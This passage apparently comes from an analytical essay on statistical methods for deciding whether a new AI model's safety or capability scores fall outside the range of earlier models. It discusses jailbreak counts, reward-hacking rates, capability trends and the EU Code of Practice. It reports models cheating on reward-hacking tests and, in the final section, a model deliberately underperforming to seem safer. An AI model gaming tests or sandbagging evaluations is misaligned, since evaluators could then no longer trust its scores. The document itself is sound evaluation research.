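The MAD also fails when more than half the scores are identical. Timm and colleagues tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either. Adding these models makes the six totals 0, 0, 0, 0, 249 and 448. The median and the MAD are then both zero, so a new model with a single universal jailbreak would be infinitely many robust standard deviations from the median.

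Robust methods also assume that the outlier doesn't belong with the other scores. That is reasonable if a bad score came from a broken test. But if the developer's normal process occasionally produces a bad model, the score is evidence about what to expect, and an evaluator who discounts it will set her limits too narrow.

### What a zero shows

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, but their safeguards may not be perfect or equally good. If a model misbehaves at a true rate p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result satisfies

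(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 prompts with no misbehaviour, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks are a sample from more than 100 million possible combinations. If they were a simple random sample, up to 0.3 per cent of the combinations, or more than 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The rule doesn't apply in the same way to the expert's 500 attacks, because they were chosen by judgement. Their failure is still informative, because the expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones on the two weaker models.

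FAR.AI also converts its results into the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this at $58 for Grok 4.5 and at more than $14,000 for each of the two models with zero counts. The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried twice as many and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled. An average that treated $14,000 as a measured cost would therefore partly reflect the size of FAR.AI's search as well as the models' security.

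Under the rule of three, evaluators also need many more prompts as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 298 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent at this standard. An evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts for a rate of one in 1,000, and about three million for a rate of one in a million.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model has a given harm rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, that result is nearly 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and raising that ratio to ten would take about 4,600 prompts. Kaur concludes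 that benchmarks of ordinary size work well for common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A more sensitive grader, or a method that provokes the harm more often in unsafe models, can help more than adding prompts.

A different problem arises when every earlier model scores zero, because the reference standard deviation is then zero and the three-standard-deviation rule flags any new model with a higher score. Suppose five earlier models each answered 1,000 prompts without any harmful response, and a new model gives one in 1,000. If all six models had the same true rate, there was a one-in-six chance that the single harmful response would come from the new one. If there were two harmful responses, the chance that both came from the new model would be 1 in 36, or 2.8 per cent. Ordinary differences between models would raise that chance, because a model with a higher rate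 would tend to produce both.

### Using ranks instead of distances

The same reasoning works for any kind of score. If the new model and the n earlier ones are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The probability that the new model ranks highest is therefore

1 / (n + 1)

If models can tie, the probability that it scores strictly higher than all the others is at most this. The formula holds for normal, skewed and bounded scores, and gives the same result on a raw, logarithmic or logit scale.

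If a new model is no different from five earlier ones, it has a one in six chance of ranking highest. The new model that misbehaved on 5.5 per cent of prompts did rank highest, but its rank alone gives a p-value of 0.17, and would give the same p-value if the model had misbehaved on 55 per cent. The t-test gave 0.018 because it also used the distance between the scores, which it converted to a probability by assuming that scores are normally distributed.

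For a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 1/(n + 1) must be 0.05, so the evaluator needs 19 earlier models. If she also flags a new lowest score, the false-alarm rate doubles to 2/(n + 1). She would then need about 740 earlier models to match the 0.27 per cent that people associate with three standard deviations.

With enough earlier models, ranking is nearly as sensitive as a t-test. If the scores are normally distributed and the new model comes from a population with a mean three standard deviations higher, it will outrank all 19 earlier models about 85 per cent of the time. A one-sided t-test with the same false-alarm rate would flag it about 88 per cent of the time.

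For a standing limit, the evaluator can use the highest earlier score as a tolerance limit. This limit fails to cover 95 per cent of the population only if all n earlier models came from the lower 95 per cent, which has a probability of 0.95^n. That probability falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so 59 models give 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. Tolerance factors based on the normal distribution can give a limit with only five models, but they are reliable only if that distribution fits the scores.

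Public leaderboards are starting to reach these sample sizes. Gray Swan's 20 reward-hacking scores would be just enough for a one-sided 5 per cent alarm. Gray Swan has also tested 54 models on resistance to chemical and biological misuse, so a limit set at the worst of those scores would cover at least 95 per cent of the population of models with about 94 per cent confidence. But the reward-hacking limit may be too high to be useful, because a new model would trigger the alarm only if it cheated in more than 62.8 per cent of runs, the highest rate among the 20.

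### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends the ranking method to other false-alarm rates and more complicated scores. The evaluator chooses a measure of how strange each observation is, calculates it for a set of past observations, and sorts the results. For a false-alarm rate of α, she sets the limit at the result in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the smallest. With 19 models and α at 5 per cent, the limit is the 19th result, which is the highest. With five models, it would be the sixth of five results, which doesn't exist, so the only valid limit is infinity. The strangeness measure can come from any predictive model, even a poor one, provided that the evaluator doesn't fit it to the same past observations she sorts. A good predictor makes the limits narrower but doesn't reduce the number of observations she needs.

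*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting a lower bound on how many times a model can answer a given prompt before its first unsafe response. Some prompts produce no unsafe response within the testing budget, so the researchers know only that the true number is higher than the number of answers they sampled. The method accounts for this incomplete data, and its bound should hold for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90 per cent. The guarantee is looser when there are fewer prompts for calibration.

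Davidov and colleagues assume that old and new prompts come independently from the same distribution. An evaluator can make this roughly true by drawing prompts at random from a large collection, but she has no similar collection of AI models to draw from. Their guarantee therefore covers new prompts for one model but does not extend to the next model.

### The worst case for three standard deviations

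Chebyshev's inequality caps the three-standard-deviation rule's false-alarm rate at 11 per cent, but only if the evaluator knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the evaluator estimates both from five earlier models, assuming that the new and earlier models are exchangeable gives a limit that accounts for this estimation.

If each of the six scores is compared with the other five, at most one can fall outside the rule's limits. A score three standard deviations from the mean of the other five is about 1.65 standard deviations from the mean of all six. The six scores' squared distances from that pooled mean, measured in pooled standard deviations, always add up to five, and two scores at 1.65 would already contribute 5.4. Each score is equally likely to be the new model's, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed one in six, or 17 per cent.

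With 19 earlier models, the same argument gives a maximum of 15 per cent, which falls towards Chebyshev's 11 per cent as the reference sample grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the actual rate with 19 models is below 1 per cent. But an evaluator who knows nothing about the distribution does better to use the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold, which guarantees a one-sided rate of 5 per cent.

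### Models from the same developer

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than normality, but AI models may not satisfy it. Models from one company share data, training methods and safeguards, so their scores tend to be similar.

In FAR.AI's tests, the two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models all scored zero, while both versions of Grok had universal jailbreaks. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test.

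The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between developers. At zero, two models from one company are no more alike than any other two, and at one they are identical. If each developer contributes m models and the intraclass correlation is r, then n models carry as much information about the mean as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

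independent ones. Ten models from two developers, five from each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to 10/4.2, or about 2.4 independent models.

The standard deviation is misleading too, because models from only two developers vary less than the wider population. If that population has variance σ², the variance among these ten models averages 0.64σ². The ordinary prediction formula then gives a variance of 0.71σ² for the gap between a new model and the mean. If the new model comes from a third developer, the true variance is 1.42σ², twice as much, so false alarms will be too common. If it comes from one of the original two, the true variance is 0.62σ², and the limits are slightly too wide.

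Ranking has the same problem. A new model that is exchangeable with ten earlier ones should rank highest one time in eleven. But if the ten come from two developers, and each developer's models are almost identical, a model from a third developer is effectively compared with two others and ranks highest about one time in three.

The intraclass correlation is hard to estimate from a few models. For the eight public reward-hacking rates, a standard analysis of variance gives about 0.33 on the percentage scale and 0.74 on the logit scale. Google's three scores, which range from 8.0 to 62.8, dominate the percentage-scale calculation. The pattern may also differ by metric. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks using planted instructions succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google is near the top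 of that test despite its weak results on reward hacking.

If models from the same developer tend to score alike, an evaluator can average each developer's scores and treat each average as one observation. This makes independence more plausible, but a handful of companies is still a very small sample. Release order can also break exchangeability, because scores may drift as companies improve their methods.

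### Choosing the reference set

Gemini 4 Neon, the latest of the eight models to appear on Gray Swan's tracker, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, this rate falls inside or outside the range of earlier models depending on which of the other seven an evaluator uses as the reference sample.

| Reference set | Mean | Standard deviation | Rule's upper limit | Result for Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) |
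|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four OpenAI and Anthropic models | 2.5% | 1.8 | 7.99% | Flagged, by a hair |
| All seven other models | 20.3% | 25.9 | 98% | Passed, half a standard deviation below the mean |
| Google's two other models | 40.7% | 31.3 | Above 100% | Passed, with the lowest score of the three |

A critic of Google could truthfully report that the model was more than three standard deviations worse than its leading rivals, and Google could just as truthfully say that it was better than average or that it cheated less than two of the company's other models. The three-standard-deviation rule flags the model for only one of the 35 possible sets of four reference models drawn from the seven. Even for that set, the score falls within the 95 per cent prediction interval, which has an upper limit of 9.0 per cent.

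For FAR.AI's results, the threshold depends even more on which models are in the reference set. If the set is the four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, every score is zero and the rule flags any model with at least one universal jailbreak. Adding Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raises that minimum to 689 universal jailbreaks.

An evaluator who picks the reference set after seeing the new score can often get the answer she wants, even if she chooses in good faith. She may exclude an old model because its safeguards seem out of date, but she might not have thought of that if the new model had scored well. She should decide whether to exclude it before the test, for a reason that doesn't depend on the new result.

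A developer's own earlier models show whether its latest one is unusual for that company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers usually compare a model with the one before it, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. For example, the expert's attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in the biological domain and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more in the other four domains. Models from all the leading companies show what safeguards are achievable, but their spread includes differences in company policy as well as ordinary variation between releases. An evaluator who needs both comparisons can choose the two reference sets in advance, divide the acceptable false-alarm rate between them, and report both results.

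## Claude Mythos Preview against a rising trend

The methods so far assume that earlier models' scores vary around a fixed average, but general capability scores usually rise with each new flagship model. A new model will therefore look unusually capable compared with the average of its predecessors, even if progress is continuing at its normal pace.

The three-standard-deviation rule can miss a large jump in a rising series because the steady rise inflates the standard deviation. Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals and score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. Their mean is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 2.45. If the pattern continues, the ninth model will score 9, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The rule would flag it only if it scored above 11.8, nearly three points higher than the pattern predicts.

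Misbehaviour rates can also follow a trend. The five earlier models in the invented example misbehaved on 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9 per cent of prompts. If they were released in that order, the rate rose by about 0.46 percentage points per model, and a straight line fitted to the scores predicts 4.4 per cent for the next model. If they were released in the reverse order, the line predicts 1.6 per cent. The new model's 5.5 per cent is 1.1 points above the first prediction and 3.9 above the second, although the earlier scores have the same mean and standard deviation in either order.

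### A capability index and a research threshold

Anthropic had to judge a new model against a rising trend when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating research. Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean two years of progress in one year.

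To look for such an acceleration, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its version, the AECI, uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Both versions rely on item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. In a common form of the theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

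1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Anthropic then plotted its own models' AECI scores against time. It fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Whether the pace appears to have more than doubled therefore depends on which of these two consecutive models is the breakpoint.

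Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because employees had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also argued that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The researchers who made the key advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. Few outsiders can check this, since Anthropic keeps the details confidential. Staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power.

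Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and published a simpler comparison alongside it. The company fitted a single line through eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic described as "within error bars", and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

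The earlier slope may look lower in this comparison partly because Anthropic had corrected the scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the first chart gave a score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that anchors the index. Correcting an anchor shifts or stretches the whole scale, which can change a slope in points per year but not the ratio of two slopes.

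### The prediction interval around a line

To decide whether 5.8 points is a lot, an evaluator needs to know how far from the line an ordinary next model might fall. The line's forecast for that model is

ŷ₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄)

where ȳ is the mean score of the earlier models, x̄ is their mean release date, b is the slope, and x₀ is the new model's release date.

As in the simple prediction interval, the new model's own distance from the true line contributes variance σ², and the error in ȳ contributes σ²/n. The evaluator also has to estimate the slope b, and the error in that estimate has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between the earlier release dates and their mean. The estimate is therefore more precise when the dates are spread out. An error in the slope matters more the further the new model's release date x₀ is from the mean date x̄, so she multiplies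 the slope's variance by (x₀ − x̄)².

These errors are independent, so their variances add up. Replacing the unknown σ with its estimate, s, gives the standard error of the forecast:

s√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The residual standard deviation, s, measures how far the earlier models typically fall from the line. To calculate it, the evaluator squares each model's vertical distance from the line, adds up the squares, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. She divides by n − 2 because she used the same data to estimate the line's height and slope. The multiplier t* comes from a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

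For eight models at times 1 to 8, x̄ is 4.5 and Sxx is 42. If the new model comes out at time 9, the sum under the square root is

1 + 1/8 + 4.5²/42 = 1.61

Its square root is 1.27. With six degrees of freedom, t* is 2.45, so the 95 per cent prediction interval extends 3.1 residual standard deviations on either side of the line. A rule that flags anything more than three residual standard deviations from the line would therefore have a false-alarm rate of about 5.6 per cent.

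The interval widens as the forecast reaches further ahead. For the sixteenth model in the sequence, it would extend about 5.1 residual standard deviations above and below the forecast. Even this width assumes that the trend stays straight, and eight models are too few to show that it will.

A small residual standard deviation can also make the prediction interval too narrow. If the five models in the invented example were released in ascending order of misbehaviour, their scores lie almost exactly on a line, and s is only 0.09 percentage points. The prediction interval for the next model would run from about 4.0 to 4.8 per cent, and the new model's 5.5 would be far outside it. But if each model answered 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone should scatter the scores by about 0.54 points around any line, and a fit this close would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Using 0.54 instead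 of 0.09, with the normal multiplier of 1.96, gives an upper limit of 5.9 per cent, so the new model is within the range.

### Was 5.8 points outside the range?

Whether Mythos Preview falls outside the expected range depends on how closely the eight earlier models followed their trend line. abstatisticalconsulting complains that Anthropic shared the scores only as a hard-to-read chart, so the table shows results for several values of s. These results assume that the models were evenly spaced.

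| Residual standard deviation | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval | Two-sided p-value for a gap of 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 3.1 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 points | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 points | 6.2 | 0.06 |
| 3.0 points | 9.3 | 0.18 |

Mythos Preview is outside the interval only if the residual standard deviation is below about 1.9 points. Using the actual release dates would barely change this threshold. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, a somewhat shorter gap than was usual between the earlier models. Even if a new model arrives after half the usual gap, the multiplier falls only from 3.1 to 3.0.

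The 1.0-point gap for Opus 4.7 would fall outside the interval only if s were below about 0.3, which is implausible for an index with error bars several points wide. We can therefore safely call Opus 4.7 ordinary without knowing s exactly, but we would need its value to call Mythos Preview extraordinary.

The ordinary three-standard-deviation rule would have flagged neither model. If the eight earlier models were evenly spaced over about two years, the trend alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about nine points. Mythos Preview would be about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean.

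### A trend with published figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, gives figures for a narrower measure of research ability, which is how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026 the company discovered that earlier runs had used different types of processor, and it repeated the test on fixed hardware. Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold, while Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 30.1 to 30.8. Mythos Preview's speedup went from 1.4 times Opus 4.6's to twice as large because the hardware changed, so part of any apparent change in a trend can come from the test.

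Six models that came out before Mythos Preview achieved these speedups in the repeated test:

| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.52 |

Speedups tend to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so a straight line fits their logarithms better. A line fitted to the logarithms by release date implies growth of about 33 per cent a month and predicts a 50-fold speedup for Mythos Preview. The 95 per cent prediction interval runs from about 15-fold to 175-fold, so the actual 61-fold speedup is well inside it.

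Mythos 5 achieved a 70-fold speedup, below the roughly 90-fold speedup predicted by the trend line. This task shows no sign of acceleration, but it is a weak test because Mythos Preview could have reached three times the forecast speedup and still fallen within the prediction interval.

### Error bars, confidence bands and prediction bands

A chart like Anthropic's can show three kinds of range. An error bar shows the uncertainty in one model's score. A confidence band around the fitted line shows the uncertainty in the true trend. A prediction band also surrounds the line but is wider, because it shows where a new model's score might fall.

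For eight evenly spaced models, the 95 per cent confidence band at the ninth position extends 1.9 residual standard deviations either side of the trend line, and the prediction band extends 3.1. If the residual standard deviation were two points, the bands would extend 3.8 and 6.2 points. A model 5.8 points from the line would then fall outside the confidence band but inside the prediction band. Someone who used the confidence band would flag an ordinary model, which is the same mistake as comparing a patient with the confidence interval for the controls' mean.

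Anthropic calculated the error bars on its chart by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95 per cent of the results. The bars show how much a score depends on individual benchmarks, but not how far ordinary models fall from the trend.

Anthropic's error bars may also be too short. Any two random subsets of 80 per cent of the benchmarks have most of their benchmarks in common, so they tend to give similar results. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the standard deviation across such subsets is only half the average's standard error. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but if the same holds roughly, the error bars should be about twice as long, a correction the bootstrap doesn't need.

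Whether Mythos Preview falls outside the limits could depend on the size of its standard error. In June, Anthropic gave the model a score of 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. Suppose the earlier models had a residual standard deviation of only one point. Combining the new model's standard error with the uncertainty in the line puts the limits about 3.7 points either side of the line, so a gap of 5.8 points falls outside them. If the true standard error is 3.4 points, the limits are 6.8 points away and the gap falls inside. The limits would be narrower if errors in the index tend to raise or lower neighbouring models together, because those errors partly cancel when an evaluator compares the models.

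### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio with Mythos Preview, the model that departed from the trend. It calculated the ratio at three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. This fixed rule gives an evaluator less freedom than searching the chart for the biggest bend, but an evaluator who reports only the highest of the three ratios will still find acceleration too often.

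The latest breakpoint also gives the least reliable slope. With a break at Opus 4.6, the later line depends on at most two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. At 13.6 points a year, ordinary progress over two months is 2.3 points, so a small error in either score changes the slope a lot. Suppose the later line joins the two models and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Even if progress had not accelerated, the ratio would exceed 2 about 20 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of one point, it would do so about 5 per cent of the time.

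The choice of date matters for the same reason. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would increase the model's distance above the line from 5.8 to about 7.4 points. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models. An evaluator should use the same kind of date for every model, because earlier models also existed internally before their release.

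To check whether its method would have found a break at every release, Anthropic recalculated the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This is a useful safeguard, but eight earlier models allow few comparisons. The first two only establish a line, which leaves six earlier forecasts to compare with the one for Mythos Preview. If the line's assumptions hold, dividing each forecast error by the square root in the prediction formula makes all seven errors equally variable. Mythos Preview would then have a one-in-seven chance of having the largest upward error even if the trend had not changed, so ranking the errors could not give a p-value below 0.14.

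Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models to check whether the result held. It found an upward bend, but says the bend's size varied significantly with the data and method.

### Counting only record-setting models

The AECI trend line includes only models that set a new record among Anthropic's models, each at its highest-scoring setting. This makes sense for tracking the company's best capability, but it distorts the scatter around the line. A model is more likely to be included if its measured score is too high by chance, and may be left out if the score is too low. The included models tend to follow the line more closely than releases in general, so the prediction interval is too narrow for judging an ordinary new model.

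Opus 4.1's training speedup was slightly lower than Opus 4's, so it would not count as a record. Leaving it out reduces the residual standard deviation of the log speedups from 0.35 to 0.27.

Because the method counts only records, it is also slow to detect a return to the old pace. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend takes about five months to rise by 5.8 points. Any model exactly on the old line during that time would score below Mythos Preview and leave the slope ratio unchanged. Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, were both on the old line, and neither changed the ratio.

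Anthropic has had to use judgement in applying the rule of including every model that beats the previous best. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the company's highest score so far, but it did not count this as a record because the score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. That is reasonable, but the strict rule would have included Opus 5.

### Too few hard benchmarks

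Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this made the model's score more uncertain, because few tests were near its level.

Under item response theory, a test gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has about an even chance of answering each question correctly. The information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.02 when p is 98 per cent. A benchmark on which the model scores 98 per cent therefore gives roughly a thirteenth as much information as one on which it scores 50 per cent, if both have the same number of questions and those questions separate stronger from weaker models equally well. Near the top of the scale, a single faulty question can look like a large difference in capability.

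The results also depend on which hard benchmarks the evaluator includes. Anthropic calls this choice its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches. On those 11, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Mythos Preview therefore led Opus 4.7 by 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 implied by their earlier distances from the trend line. This is some evidence that the lead didn't depend on a few unusual tests, though the two sets may overlap.

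### Acceleration, one jump, or on trend

When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, it wrote that its capability trajectory had "bent upward", but that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. When Opus 4.7 scored almost exactly on the old trend line, Mowshowitz took the view that Mythos Preview was instead simply a bigger model, and that it scored high because it was able to use its extra size.

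If Mythos Preview was a single jump, the next large model should continue from the new level at the old pace, but if progress had accelerated, that model should move further from the old line.

Mythos 5 followed 63 days later and scored 161.3, which was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview's 158.9. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the gain would have been about 2.3 points. It would have been about 4.4 points if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86, and about 10 points if it had risen by a factor of 4.28. Anthropic concluded that its models had moved up once and then continued at the old pace, and that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

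There is good evidence against the sharpest acceleration, but a moderate one is harder to rule out. Mythos 5's interval runs from 157.3 to 165.4. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2.9 to 7.6 points. That excludes a gain of 10 points but includes gains of 2.3 and 4.4. Wider error bars would make the comparison less decisive, though any errors shared by the two models would cancel.

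METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's system card quotes METR's description of the model as a "roughly on-trend" advance. That description is compatible with a single jump, because a model can be on trend relative to its immediate predecessors and still be well above the trend line that came before them.

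Size alone may not explain the jump, because Opus 5 also scored above the old trend. Anthropic reports that it was the first Opus-class model to do so. Its score was about five points above the old line extended to July, and the two Mythos models were a similar distance above the line. Advances first made for the larger models may have carried over to Opus 5, or progress may have sped up. Anthropic sees no sign of further acceleration but says that the evidence is not conclusive.

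The AECI can't show whether AI is causing the acceleration, a question that has since become more contentious. In September, Anthropic said that its internal measures for Claude Opus 5.5 did not show AI doubling the pace of development. It announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz disputes the company's decision that this model had not crossed the research threshold either. He cites a METR report estimating that AI research inside Anthropic has sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability.

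### Extrapolating to another measure

Analysts may also be tempted to use a trend to predict one score from another. abstatisticalconsulting compared earlier models' AECI scores with METR's time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A line relating the AECI to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance (R² above 0.99). It predicted a horizon of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview.

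A high R² is not strong evidence here, because any two measures that both rise steadily over time will be closely correlated. Mythos Preview was also beyond the range of the earlier data. METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours, so its tests could not confirm a 40-hour horizon. abstatisticalconsulting acknowledges this, and expected its predicted 80 per cent horizon of 5.5 hours to be easier to check.

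### Adjusting for capability instead of date

Release date only roughly explains changes in safety scores. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. An evaluator can therefore replace release date with a capability score in the regression. The prediction interval then shows where the new model's safety score should fall if it relates to capability as earlier models' scores did.

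Adjusting for capability instead of release order makes the most difference when capability jumps. In the invented example, suppose the earlier models came out in ascending order of misbehaviour, each four capability points above the last, and the new model is ten points above its predecessor. A line based on release order predicts a misbehaviour rate of 4.4 per cent, while one based on capability predicts 5.1 per cent. The upper limit also rises, from 5.9 to about 7.0 per cent, partly because the new model is further from the middle of the data. Adjusting for capability therefore loosens the limit most for the models that advance furthest, which are also the ones where the evaluator has the least relevant experience.

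Errors in the capability scores also make the fitted slope too shallow. If the earlier models' scores have a standard deviation of nine points and contain independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the slope will be about 5 per cent too shallow on average. If the evaluator uses only models of similar capability, whose scores have a standard deviation of three points, the slope will be about 44 per cent too shallow.

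Capability doesn't explain every safety result. From least to most capable, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are within about three AECI points of one another. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview, but then found Opus 5 to be its best-aligned model so far on the automated behavioural audit. Alignment didn't steadily worsen with capability across these models, though three are too few to establish a pattern.

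Adjusting for capability shows whether a model is less safe than expected for its capability, not whether it is less safe than the models people already use. If a model misbehaves twice as often as its predecessor, users will encounter twice as much misbehaviour for the same amount of use, even if its capability fully explains the increase.

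## The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A prediction interval needs several earlier models, but European rules let a developer compare a new model with just one. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). A developer that signs the Code can skip some of the work for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model.

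### What the Code requires

A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can qualify as a safe reference model for a particular risk even if it never went through the full risk assessment. For a later model, the developer must have completed that assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. In both cases, the developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think the risk unacceptable.

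The new model must also meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also not know of any difference in design, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

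Low scores count as safer here because the benchmarks measure capability. The Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A misbehaviour rate is instead evidence about a model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, and there is no numerical rule for propensities.

If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. It must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

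METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these conditions into company policy. It requires the new model to score "equal to or below the safe reference model" on capability benchmarks, again within a negligible margin of error. It adds a requirement to consider differences in how people will use the model. The developer still promises to run lighter tests on a model that qualifies and to watch for unexpected behaviour. METR wrote the framework for a hypothetical company and doesn't present it as its own recommendation.

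### What counts as a negligible error

Neither document specifies how large a negligible error can be, though that limit will often decide the outcome. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, it has about an even chance of scoring higher by luck on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores no higher on any of them is about one in 1,000.

If a developer treats two scores as equal whenever their difference is within the error bars, it can make its model more likely to qualify by testing it less, because shorter tests have wider error bars. The Code's instruction to allow for measurement errors and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" suggests that uncertainty should instead make it harder for a model to qualify.

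Errors can also systematically favour the new model. If evaluators fail to bring out its full abilities, or it deliberately underperforms, its low scores will make it look safer than it is.

### Why one reference model isn't enough for an interval

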